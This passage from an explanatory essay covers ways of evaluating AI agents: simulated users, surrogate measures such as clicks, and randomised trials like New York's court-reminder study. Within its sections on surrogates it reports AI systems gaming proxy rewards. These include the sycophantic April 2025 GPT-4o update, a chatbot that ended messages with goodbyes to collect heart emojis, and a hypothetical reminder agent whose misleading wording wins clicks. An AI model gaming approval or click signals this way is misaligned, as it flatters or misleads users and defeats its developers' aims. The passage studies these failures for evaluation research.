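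Part of this error would appear even with a perfect simulator. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, and its measured success rate would then be zero. On a second round of attempts, the tasks that had looked hardest would look easier and those that had looked easiest would look harder, whoever played the customer. The experiment did not include a second round with the same simulator, so we can't tell how much of the 15.1 points this effect explains.

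The differences between groups of people are harder to explain away, since all of them worked from the same pool of tasks.

| Age of US participants | Success rate, Standard American English | Calibration error, Standard American English | Success rate, African American Vernacular English | Calibration error, African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
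| 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 | 33.4% | 20.5 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It grew from 8 percentage points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest, although the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 members. Because all the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, the data can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

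In the other three countries, where all participants were between 18 and 34, the agent's success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, with calibration errors of 18.9, 15.6 and 17.6 respectively. The differences in success rates between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

A developer who tested only with simulated customers would have seen a single success rate of 50% and no sign that the agent served some people much worse than others. Relying on such a test could be a serious mistake for a court, because a reminder system that works well on average may work badly for the people most likely to be arrested.

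The causes of failure also differed between simulated and real customers. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with real ones. In the conversations with real people, the customer was usually responsible, often because of a misunderstanding or a forgotten request. A developer who worked from the simulated failures would focus on the agent's execution and might never teach it to notice when a customer is confused.

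These results were sensitive to small changes in the simulator. When the researchers asked the simulated customer to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and city increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

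Neither experiment on τ-bench shows whether simulators rank agents correctly, because people talked to only one agent in each. For a developer choosing between two agents, the ranking matters more than the exact scores, so a simulator that adds ten points to both is still useful. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many agents with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking stays the same. This seems a good use of a limited budget.

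The participants in both experiments were also role-playing. Those who failed to return the air purifier did not have to keep a product they didn't want. Real customers may be more persistent or angrier, and the gap between them and simulated customers could be larger or smaller than the one measured here.

### Medical advice that gets lost

The gap was much wider in an experiment where people had to understand the AI system's advice and act on it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems to imagine having. The ten scenarios included a bleed in the brain, gallstones and a common cold. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain their symptoms.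 Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used the models.

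The conversations show where the information was lost. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out symptoms needed to identify the condition. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The effect of such omissions is visible in how often the models mentioned a relevant condition at any point in the conversation:

| Model | Given the whole scenario | In conversation with a person |
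|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants lost roughly as much between the conversation and their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

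The models' inconsistent answers contributed to the confusion. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% probably overstates the harm done by conversation. One correct condition was enough for a point, so a model that listed many conditions had an advantage over a person who named one or two. The choice of action doesn't have this problem, because everyone had to pick one of five options. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. This gap is smaller, but there was still no measurable difference between the choices of people using the models and those of the control group.

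#### Simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in the role of the patient. It read the scenario, asked one of the three models for advice and answered the same two questions. These simulated patients did better than people on both questions, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right action in 57.3%.

Simulation could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people would find hard. To test this, the researchers fitted a line that predicts real patients' accuracy on each scenario from simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated patients do 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real patients do too. A slope of 0 would mean no relation. The results, with their margins of error, were:

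| Model giving advice | Slope for the choice of action | Slope for naming a condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The slopes for the choice of action slightly understate how well simulated patients predicted real ones. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or none did. If real patients' accuracy ranged only from 20% to 70%, even a simulator that put the scenarios in the right order would have a slope of about 0.5. This all-or-none pattern can't explain the slopes for naming a condition, which are all close to zero. With ten scenarios per model, the estimates are imprecise, but there is no sign that simulated patients predicted which conditions real ones would miss. Scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions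 were hardly better predictors.

#### Would newer models do better?

The participants used models from 2024, and current ones know more medicine and may be better at asking about missing symptoms. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models and human participants. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios about how urgently someone needs care. Scores differed between exam-style questions and messages written the way a patient might write them. This is a reason to be cautious about exam scores, but no patients read the models' answers in that study.

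*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, a larger experiment in October 2026, offered chatbots to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health app. Those who used versions designed to prepare them for a doctor's visit were more likely to feel prepared than those who used a plain chatbot. Participants didn't have to identify a condition or decide where to seek care, so the result doesn't show whether newer models have solved the problem that Bean and colleagues found.

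### Predicting the results of experiments

The simulated customers and patients had to hold a conversation, where small errors can accumulate from turn to turn. A language model might do better at predicting how people respond to a single text, which is closer to what the city needs for a plain one-way reminder.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants. In each experiment, people read different texts and then answered the same questions, and the effect of a text was the difference it made to the average answer. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as a varied sample of Americans would and calculated the same differences from its answers. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.85,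 where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly in line and 0 that they are unrelated. GPT-4's predictions were at least as good as those of human forecasters.

The version later published in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's training data ended before many of the experiments were published, so the model can't have memorized all the results.

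*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by a group that includes Olivier Toubia of Columbia University, reached a much less favorable conclusion. The group gave language models the earlier survey answers of particular people, so that each model could act as one person's "digital twin". They then ran 19 studies with both the people and their twins and compared 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged only about 0.2.

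These results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose that person $i$, after reading text $t$, gives the answer

$$Y_i(t) = \mu_t + u_i,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average answer to that text and $u_i$ is how far this person usually differs from the average. The effect of one text compared with another is $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, and $u_i$ disappears from it. A model that knows every $\mu_t$ and nothing about any $u_i$ would predict the effects perfectly. But within a single study, where everyone reads the same text, its guesses about who answers what would have a correlation of zero with the truth. Hewitt and Ashokkumar's correlation runs across effects, and Toubia's runs across people. People's own answers to a question also vary somewhat from day to day, which limits how well any twin could do.

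The city could therefore have some confidence in a language model's prediction of which of two very different reminders works better on average, but much less in its prediction of which residents need a phone call.

Even the favorable result is of limited use to the city. A correlation does not depend on the scale of the predictions. If three messages raise attendance by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is 1, but a city that budgeted on the predictions would expect five times the actual gain. The 476 effects also come from very different experiments, and it is easier to tell a strong effect in one experiment from a weak one in another than to rank five competent versions of the same reminder. Outside judges failed at that kind of ranking with the gym programmes. Finally, the participants only had to answer survey questions, while the city's residents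 have to get to a courthouse on a weekday morning.

#### Predictions alongside people

Researchers can also use a model's predictions to supplement data from people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* mainly studies this approach, and concludes that simulated responses are unreliable as substitutes for human subjects.

With a standard statistical adjustment, the city could use a model's predictions to test the reminders on fewer people. Suppose the model predicts, before the city randomly assigns the reminders, how likely each resident is to come to court. If the predictions have a correlation of $\rho$ with what residents then do, adjusting for them leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the variation among residents, so the city can measure the average effect just as precisely with about that fraction of the people. With $\rho = 0.7$, it would need only 51% as many.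 With $\rho = 0.2$, the correlation for the digital twins, it would need 96%, which is hardly worth the effort. But poor predictions do little damage, because random assignment still makes the comparison fair.

### Training on simulated players, testing on real ones

The most encouraging use of simulated people so far comes from a simple game. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) wanted an AI system to find a rule for sharing money that most people would vote for. Four players with unequal starting sums decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew, and a rule determined how much each player got back. An equal split rewards players who contribute nothing, while paying players in proportion to their contributions favors those who started rich.

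The researchers recorded people playing and trained simulated players to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to search for a rule that would win the simulated players' votes, which required far more games than they could have run with people. New groups of real people then played under the resulting rule and under rules designed by humans, and voted on which they preferred. The AI system's rule won a majority of the votes. It compensated players who had started with less by considering what share of their own money they contributed, and it gave very little back to players who kept most of theirs.

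This succeeded where simulated customers and patients did poorly, probably for several reasons. The simulated players had learned from people playing this game, whereas the customers and patients were general-purpose models given a page of instructions. Players only chose an amount of money, so the recorded games could cover most of what a player might do. The researchers also didn't have to assume the simulated votes were accurate, because real players cast the votes that counted.

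The city could copy this procedure for choices that its records cover well, such as when to send a standard reminder. It could train simulated residents on past attendance, let the agent try thousands of schedules on them, and then test the best two or three on real people. The real test would take longer than it did in the game, where results were available as soon as the players had voted, because the city would have to wait for the hearings.

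## Early measures used in place of later outcomes

The city's agent sends a reminder today for a court date three weeks away, so the city must wait that long to see whether the resident comes. Finding out whether reminders also keep people out of jail may take a year, and the city may have replaced the agent twice by then.

People who can't wait for the outcome they care about often use a surrogate, an earlier outcome they can measure in its place. Cancer researchers use tumor size in place of survival, and education researchers use test scores in place of adult earnings. Suppose a city's court reminders each have a "confirm" button. Clicks arrive within hours, and residents who click are more likely to come to court than those who don't. Whether the city can judge a new message by its clicks depends on why residents who click are more likely to attend.

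### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, explain how to turn early measures into an estimate of a later effect. Their method combines two sets of data. One is an experiment that records who got the treatment and the early measures $S$, but not yet the later outcome $Y$. The other is a set of older records that contain both $S$ and $Y$, but not who got the treatment. Both also contain background characteristics $X$, such as a resident's age and past missed hearings. The calculation has three steps:

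1. Use the older records to estimate the average later outcome for people with given early measures and characteristics, $h(S,X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S,X]$. This function is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate $h(S,X)$ for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the untreated group's average from the treated group's.

Suppose that, in the city's records, 90% of the residents who clicked "confirm" came to court, compared with 60% of those who didn't click. The city then randomly assigns residents an old message or a new one, and 40% click on the old message and 60% on the new. The index predicts attendance of $0.4 \times 90 + 0.6 \times 60 = 72\%$ with the old message and 78% with the new. This gives the city an estimated effect of 6 percentage points before any of these residents' hearings take place.

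The estimate is right only under three assumptions. One is that the treated and untreated groups are comparable, which random assignment ensures. Another is that the relation between the early measures and the later outcome is the same in the older records as in the experiment. This could fail if residents used to confirm by typing in a case number and can now confirm with one careless tap.

The most demanding assumption is called surrogacy. Once $S$ and $X$ are known, knowing whether someone got the treatment must not help to predict $Y$. This means the treatment must affect the later outcome only through the early measures, and no hidden trait may influence both the measures and the outcome. Clicks probably don't meet this condition, because organised people tend both to click and to come to court. A message that only gets more clicks from organised people would not change attendance, and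 the estimated 6-point effect would not be real. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for cases with hidden traits like this.

Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions can't be tested with data of this kind. To test surrogacy, the city would need $Y$ for the people in the experiment, and it was trying to avoid that wait. It can make the assumption more plausible by adding early measures, such as whether residents looked up directions to the courthouse or asked about parking, which help distinguish people who are probably preparing to go from those who only tapped a button.

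### When the treatment has another effect

Suppose that clicking really does help, because it adds the hearing to the resident's calendar, and that the new message raises attendance by 2 points in this way. But its stern tone also frightens some residents into staying away, whether or not they click, which lowers attendance by 3 points. The true effect is

$$2 + (-3) = -1.$$

The city estimated $h$ from records of an older, milder message, so the index leaves out the effect of the tone and comes out at +2. A larger experiment would not correct this error and would only make the city more certain of the wrong answer.

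The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from heart medicine. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, they had no verified evidence that this reduced sudden deaths. To test whether it did, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned 1,498 patients to encainide, flecainide or a placebo and followed them for ten months on average.

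| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The trial's organisers stopped the two drugs early because of these deaths, according to Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. About 8.3% of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% on placebo. The trial had admitted only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment had already succeeded on the early measure in every patient. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that a follow-on trial of a third drug, moricizine, also ended early, partly because too many patients died in their first two weeks on it.

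The extra beats do predict death, but a good predictor of an outcome may be a poor target for treatment. It may be only a sign of the damage that kills people, or the treatment may do harm in some other way. The researchers could not determine how these drugs killed patients.

Doctors may since have made the opposite mistake. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that they wrongly extended the trial's result to patients with quite different heart conditions. Even a trial that measures deaths directly tests a treatment only in the kind of patient it enrolled.

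### How often do early measures work?

One notorious failure doesn't show that surrogates usually fail. Athey and colleagues tested their surrogate index on a nine-year randomised trial of a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. They treated Riverside County as the new experiment and hid its long-term results. They estimated the index from the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, using early employment, earnings and welfare payments.

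Over the full 36 quarters, the programme raised average employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points. The table compares two ways of predicting this number from early data. The simple estimate assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of data | Simple estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

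After a year and a half, the index was almost exact, while the simple estimate was nearly twice the true effect. Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, which produced large early gains that later faded. The index allowed for the fading because the other counties' records showed how well early work predicted later work.

This result is impressive, but the case was favorable. The early measures included employment itself, and the first six quarters made up a sixth of the outcome being predicted. With only one quarter of data, the index was far too low, and an analyst without the later results could not have been sure that six quarters were enough. The researchers' test also found that the relation between early and later outcomes differed somewhat between Riverside and the other counties. Almost all of the precision came from the surrogacy assumption, without which six quarters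 of data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Athey and colleagues suggest building a "library" of early measures that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that later users would have some reason to trust them.

Online companies have the most experience with using early measures, because they run thousands of A/B tests, randomised trials that give different users different versions of a product. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested an index that predicts later results from early data. They compared its predictions from 14 days of data with the results after 63 days in 200 tests at Netflix. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, though this figure overstates the index's accuracy a little because most of the changes had no clear effect at either point. Of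 the changes that the index would have launched, 79% had a clear benefit after 63 days. It identified 65% of all the changes that had a clear benefit and never recommended one that turned out to be clearly harmful. Missing about a third of the beneficial changes may be acceptable, because tests that take less than a quarter of the time let the company try many more ideas.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that an effect seldom changes from good to bad over time, and that it is often hard to find a better predictor of an outcome than its own early value. But they also described cases where the direction did change. For some users, Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and pages full of advertisements. Those users were more active after a month but less active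 after two years. When Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

In both cases, the early measure favored something that people respond to at once and tire of later. This problem may be rare for a company that tests small changes to a film catalogue, but an AI system that can write anything to anyone has many more ways to get a quick response.

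### What happens when a system is trained on the early measure

The weaknesses of a surrogate, like mistakes in a rubric, matter more in training than in a test, because training pushes the system toward whatever gets the most clicks. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that learns that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. More people will be active on day 7, but the old relation with day 60 will no longer hold, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

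If the city rewards its agent for clicks, the agent might discover that the message "Tap confirm to take care of your court date" gets 80% of residents to click. The index would predict 84% attendance, the best result so far. But some residents will reasonably think that tapping has taken care of their court date, and will stay home.

#### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

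The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are an early measure of whether an answer was good for the user, and they are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

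Before the launch, the company's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests, which included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy as a problem.

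OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update because users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April, the problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version. It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

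OpenAI's account shows that every measure based on users' immediate reactions favored a model that the company withdrew within days. Perhaps OpenAI should simply have listened to its experts, but its account doesn't include how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. It also doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes, and it includes no measurement of what happened to users who followed the model's advice.

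#### Hearts and goodbyes

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta ran a more controlled test of approval as a reward in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They wanted a signal that would reflect long-term satisfaction, and chose the heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's message. Among new users, a share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day went with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week.

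Researchers trained a model to predict which chatbot answers would get a heart from users. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to get hearts, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The researchers then used the same score as a training reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

With a small weight on hearts, users gave 9.7% more of them. Tripling the weight raised the increase to 28%, but the model's scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The model also learned to end messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give a heart when they close a friendly conversation, so a model can get more hearts by saying goodbye. Users did give more hearts, but this doesn't show that more of them came back, which was the reason for choosing hearts.

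User approval can also be misleading, because users may rate risky conversations more highly than others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude by whether they might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare. About 0.08% of conversations had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, most commonly because Claude validated what the user already believed. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than usual. These conversations did not necessarily cause harm, but a developer who trained on the ratings would reward the riskier ones.

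#### Is approval the main cause of sycophancy?

Many researchers assume that models become sycophantic because developers train them on people's preferences. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), this happens only if sycophantic answers are more common among a model's highest-rewarded answers than among its answers in general. If 20% of its answers flatter the user but 50% of the best-rewarded ones do, training will increase the flattery. Reward models, which predict people's preferences and supply the reward during training, have this bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on questions where each scored the right answer higher when the user made no suggestion. A user's suggestion significantly swayed all five, though it swayed the four newer ones much less than the oldest.

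Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that three small open models learned most of their sycophancy from ordinary text and example answers, before preference training began. They ran three tests of sycophancy on each model after every stage of its training. Preference training increased the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase, nearly 12 points on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came in one model's final stage of training, which used verifiable rewards.

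Thumbs ratings may still have contributed to the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update, because the three models in these results learned from prepared pairs of better and worse answers, whereas OpenAI used reactions from people in the middle of their own conversations. But the results make it unlikely that removing user approval from training would be enough to end sycophancy.

### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

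People might give better ratings if they waited until they knew how the advice had turned out. But waiting is slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice to collect ratings would be unethical. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes hindsight simulation, in which a language model predicts the consequences of the advice and the evaluator sees the prediction before rating it.

In their main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products whose features only the chatbot can see. The training data come from the following procedure:

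1. The customer asks about a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution.
2. The chatbot answers, and the customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A simulation reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The evaluator compares two such interactions and chooses the better one, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers like it.

With ordinary feedback, the evaluator skips step 3 and has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot can influence that guess by claiming that a television has 8K resolution. When the evaluator sees the simulated outcome instead, the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes, because the outcome doesn't depend on what it claimed. In training, a language model played both the customer and the evaluator. Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people.

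Each purchasing decision was scored by a fixed rule. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. The score for buying a suitable product was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

| Average result with people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
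| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first chatbot's customers would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. Yet the two chatbots would have scored equally well in an A/B test based on immediate ratings.

This is good evidence that when people give a rating can matter a great deal. However, the outcome was easy to simulate, because the product table shows whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues expect longer chains of cause and effect to require simulations that adapt to the situation. For court reminders, the simulation would have to predict whether a resident comes to court after reading a message, and simulated people are unreliable at much easier tasks. An evaluator shown a false prediction would reward the wrong message more confidently than before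 seeing it.

### Clicks, attendance and jail

The city has an advantage over most users of surrogates because it can measure attendance within weeks. It can use clicks to discard the weakest of twenty draft messages, then wait for attendance before choosing among the rest. After each round, it can also check whether clicks still predict attendance. The city should be much more reluctant to train the agent on clicks than to screen messages with them. If it has to train on clicks, it should keep comparing them with attendance and stop training when the two begin to diverge.

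Early measures are harder to avoid when the outcome is slower. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) studied a company that wanted to raise its revenue over 18 months. After the first month, a surrogate index, which predicts a later result from early data, gave estimates that the researchers could not distinguish from the actual 18-month effect. But choosing whom to target by maximising revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on what the company already did. Early data were useful once the researchers had learned how they related to the later result, but much less useful as a goal.

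The city faces the same problem if its aim is to keep people out of jail, because attendance is then only an early measure. Most residents who come to court avoid a new warrant, but someone with a warrant from an old case may be arrested on arrival. A persuasive reminder could therefore raise attendance and also send that person to jail. To find out how often this happens, the city would have to check jail records for residents who got the reminder and for some who did not.

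## Randomised trials with people and institutions

A city can find out whether a new reminder brings more people to court by running a randomised trial, in which it chooses at random who gets the reminder. The trial measures the effect directly instead of predicting it from a rubric, a simulation or early clicks.

Let $T$ be 1 for residents whom chance assigns to get the reminder and 0 for the rest. As before, $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are a resident's outcomes with and without a reminder. The average outcome in the reminder group is

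$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=1] = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) \mid T=1] = \mathbb{E}[Y(1)].$$

The first step holds because the city sends everyone in this group a reminder. The second holds because the group was chosen at random, so on average its members are like everybody else. By the same reasoning, the other group's average equals $\mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$, and the difference between the two averages is the average effect. The argument doesn't depend on why people miss court or how the agent chooses its words.

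Some texts will never arrive, because a number is wrong or a phone is switched off. The city should still count these residents in the group they were randomly assigned to. If it dropped them, the reminder group would lose its hardest-to-reach members while the other group kept its own, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

### How many people a trial needs

In any single trial, the two groups will differ a little by luck, so they must be large enough for a real effect to stand out. Suppose that 40% of residents miss their court dates and the city hopes to lower this to 35%. With $n$ people in each group, the typical size of the difference due to luck, called the standard error, is

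$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}{n}},$$

where $\bar{p} = 0.375$ is the average of the two rates. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if luck alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which takes 1.96 standard errors. They also tend to want 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, four trials in five will detect it. For this, the true difference $\delta$ has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

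$$n \approx \frac{16\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.375 \times 0.625}{0.05^2} = 1{,}500.$$

The city therefore needs about 3,000 people. If its court has 1,000 suitable hearings a month, the trial will take three months plus the wait for the last hearings. The number rises steeply as the effect gets smaller or the outcome gets rarer:

| Change that the trial should detect | People per group |
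|---|---|
| Missed dates fall from 40% to 30% | About 360 |
| Missed dates fall from 40% to 35% | 1,500 |
| Missed dates fall from 40% to 39% | About 38,000 |
| A rare harm falls from 0.4% to 0.3% | About 56,000 |

A unit test of the agent's date function takes a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time. If it fails, the developer learns which date the program got wrong. The trial takes more than three months, after which the city might have an estimate of 5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and no indication of which sentence in the message made the difference. A developer can rerun the unit test after every change to the program, but a new trial of a changed agent requires 3,000 new hearings. Training can use much noisier scores than a trial, but the developer would still have to wait weeks for each batch.

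Trials can also harm the people in them. If the reminder works as hoped, about 75 of the 1,500 people who don't get it will miss a hearing they would have attended with a reminder, and may face a warrant. Withholding the reminder is easier to justify when nobody knows whether it helps, or when the city can't yet send it to everyone.

### Court reminders in New York

New York City has run a trial very similar to the one in this example, but with fixed messages instead of an AI agent. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) studied people who had received a summons for a low-level offence such as disorderly conduct or drinking in public. Historically, about 40% of such people missed their court date, which led to an arrest warrant.

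The trial included 23,243 people who had given a police officer their mobile number. Researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group got no texts before the hearing. The other three groups got texts seven days, three days and one day before it, each stating its date and place.

| Content of the texts | Missed court | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No texts | 37.9% | – |
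| Prompts to make a plan, such as setting an alarm | 31.9% | −6.0 |
| Warning that missing court leads to a warrant | 29.0% | −8.9 |
| A mix of both | 28.0% | −9.9 |

Across all three kinds of message, the texts lowered the share of people who missed court by 8 percentage points, to 29.9%. This is strong evidence that simple reminders work, and that many people miss court because they forget or don't know the consequences.

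But even this trial was too small to rank the two best messages reliably. To detect a difference between 29% and 28% with 80% power, a trial would need about 33,000 people in each group, more than took part in the whole experiment. The same problem would arise with an AI agent that writes a different text for every resident. The city could test whether the agent raises attendance, as long as it used the same version of the agent throughout, but it could not test each message.

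The people in the trial were also unusual. Only about 11% of those who got a summons gave a phone number, and they were somewhat more likely than the others to come to court even without texts. People from neighbourhoods with more Black or Hispanic residents were less likely to give a number. The paper doesn't establish whether they declined to give one or whether officers asked them less often.

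#### A comparison without random assignment

Fishbane and colleagues also studied a new summons form that moved the court date from the bottom of the page to the top. Police officers began using it at different times, often when their pad of old forms ran out. The researchers compared people who got an officer's last old forms with people who got the same officer's first new ones. The share who missed court fell by 6.2 percentage points, from 47%.

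This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that nothing else relevant changed when an officer switched forms. The researchers checked prior summonses, types of offence and other characteristics, and found only a small difference in gender. Random assignment would have been more convincing, but a city that has already changed its forms can still learn from a comparison like this.

The researchers estimated that the texts and the new form together avoided at least 30,000 warrants in about three years. But they could not tell from their data how often such warrants led to arrests in New York. The trial therefore measured the effect on attendance well but did not show how many people the reminders had kept out of jail.

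### Software developers who misjudged their own speed

Many people who use AI systems believe they can tell whether the systems help them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial that tested this belief. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

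The effect was defined as

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time without AI}]} - 1,$$

so a negative number means that AI saves time.

| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
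| Measured in the trial | +19% |

On a task that took two hours without AI, these developers thought AI was saving them 24 minutes when it was adding about 23. The measured slowdown is very uncertain, ranging from 2% to 39%, but that range doesn't include the speedup the developers believed they had.

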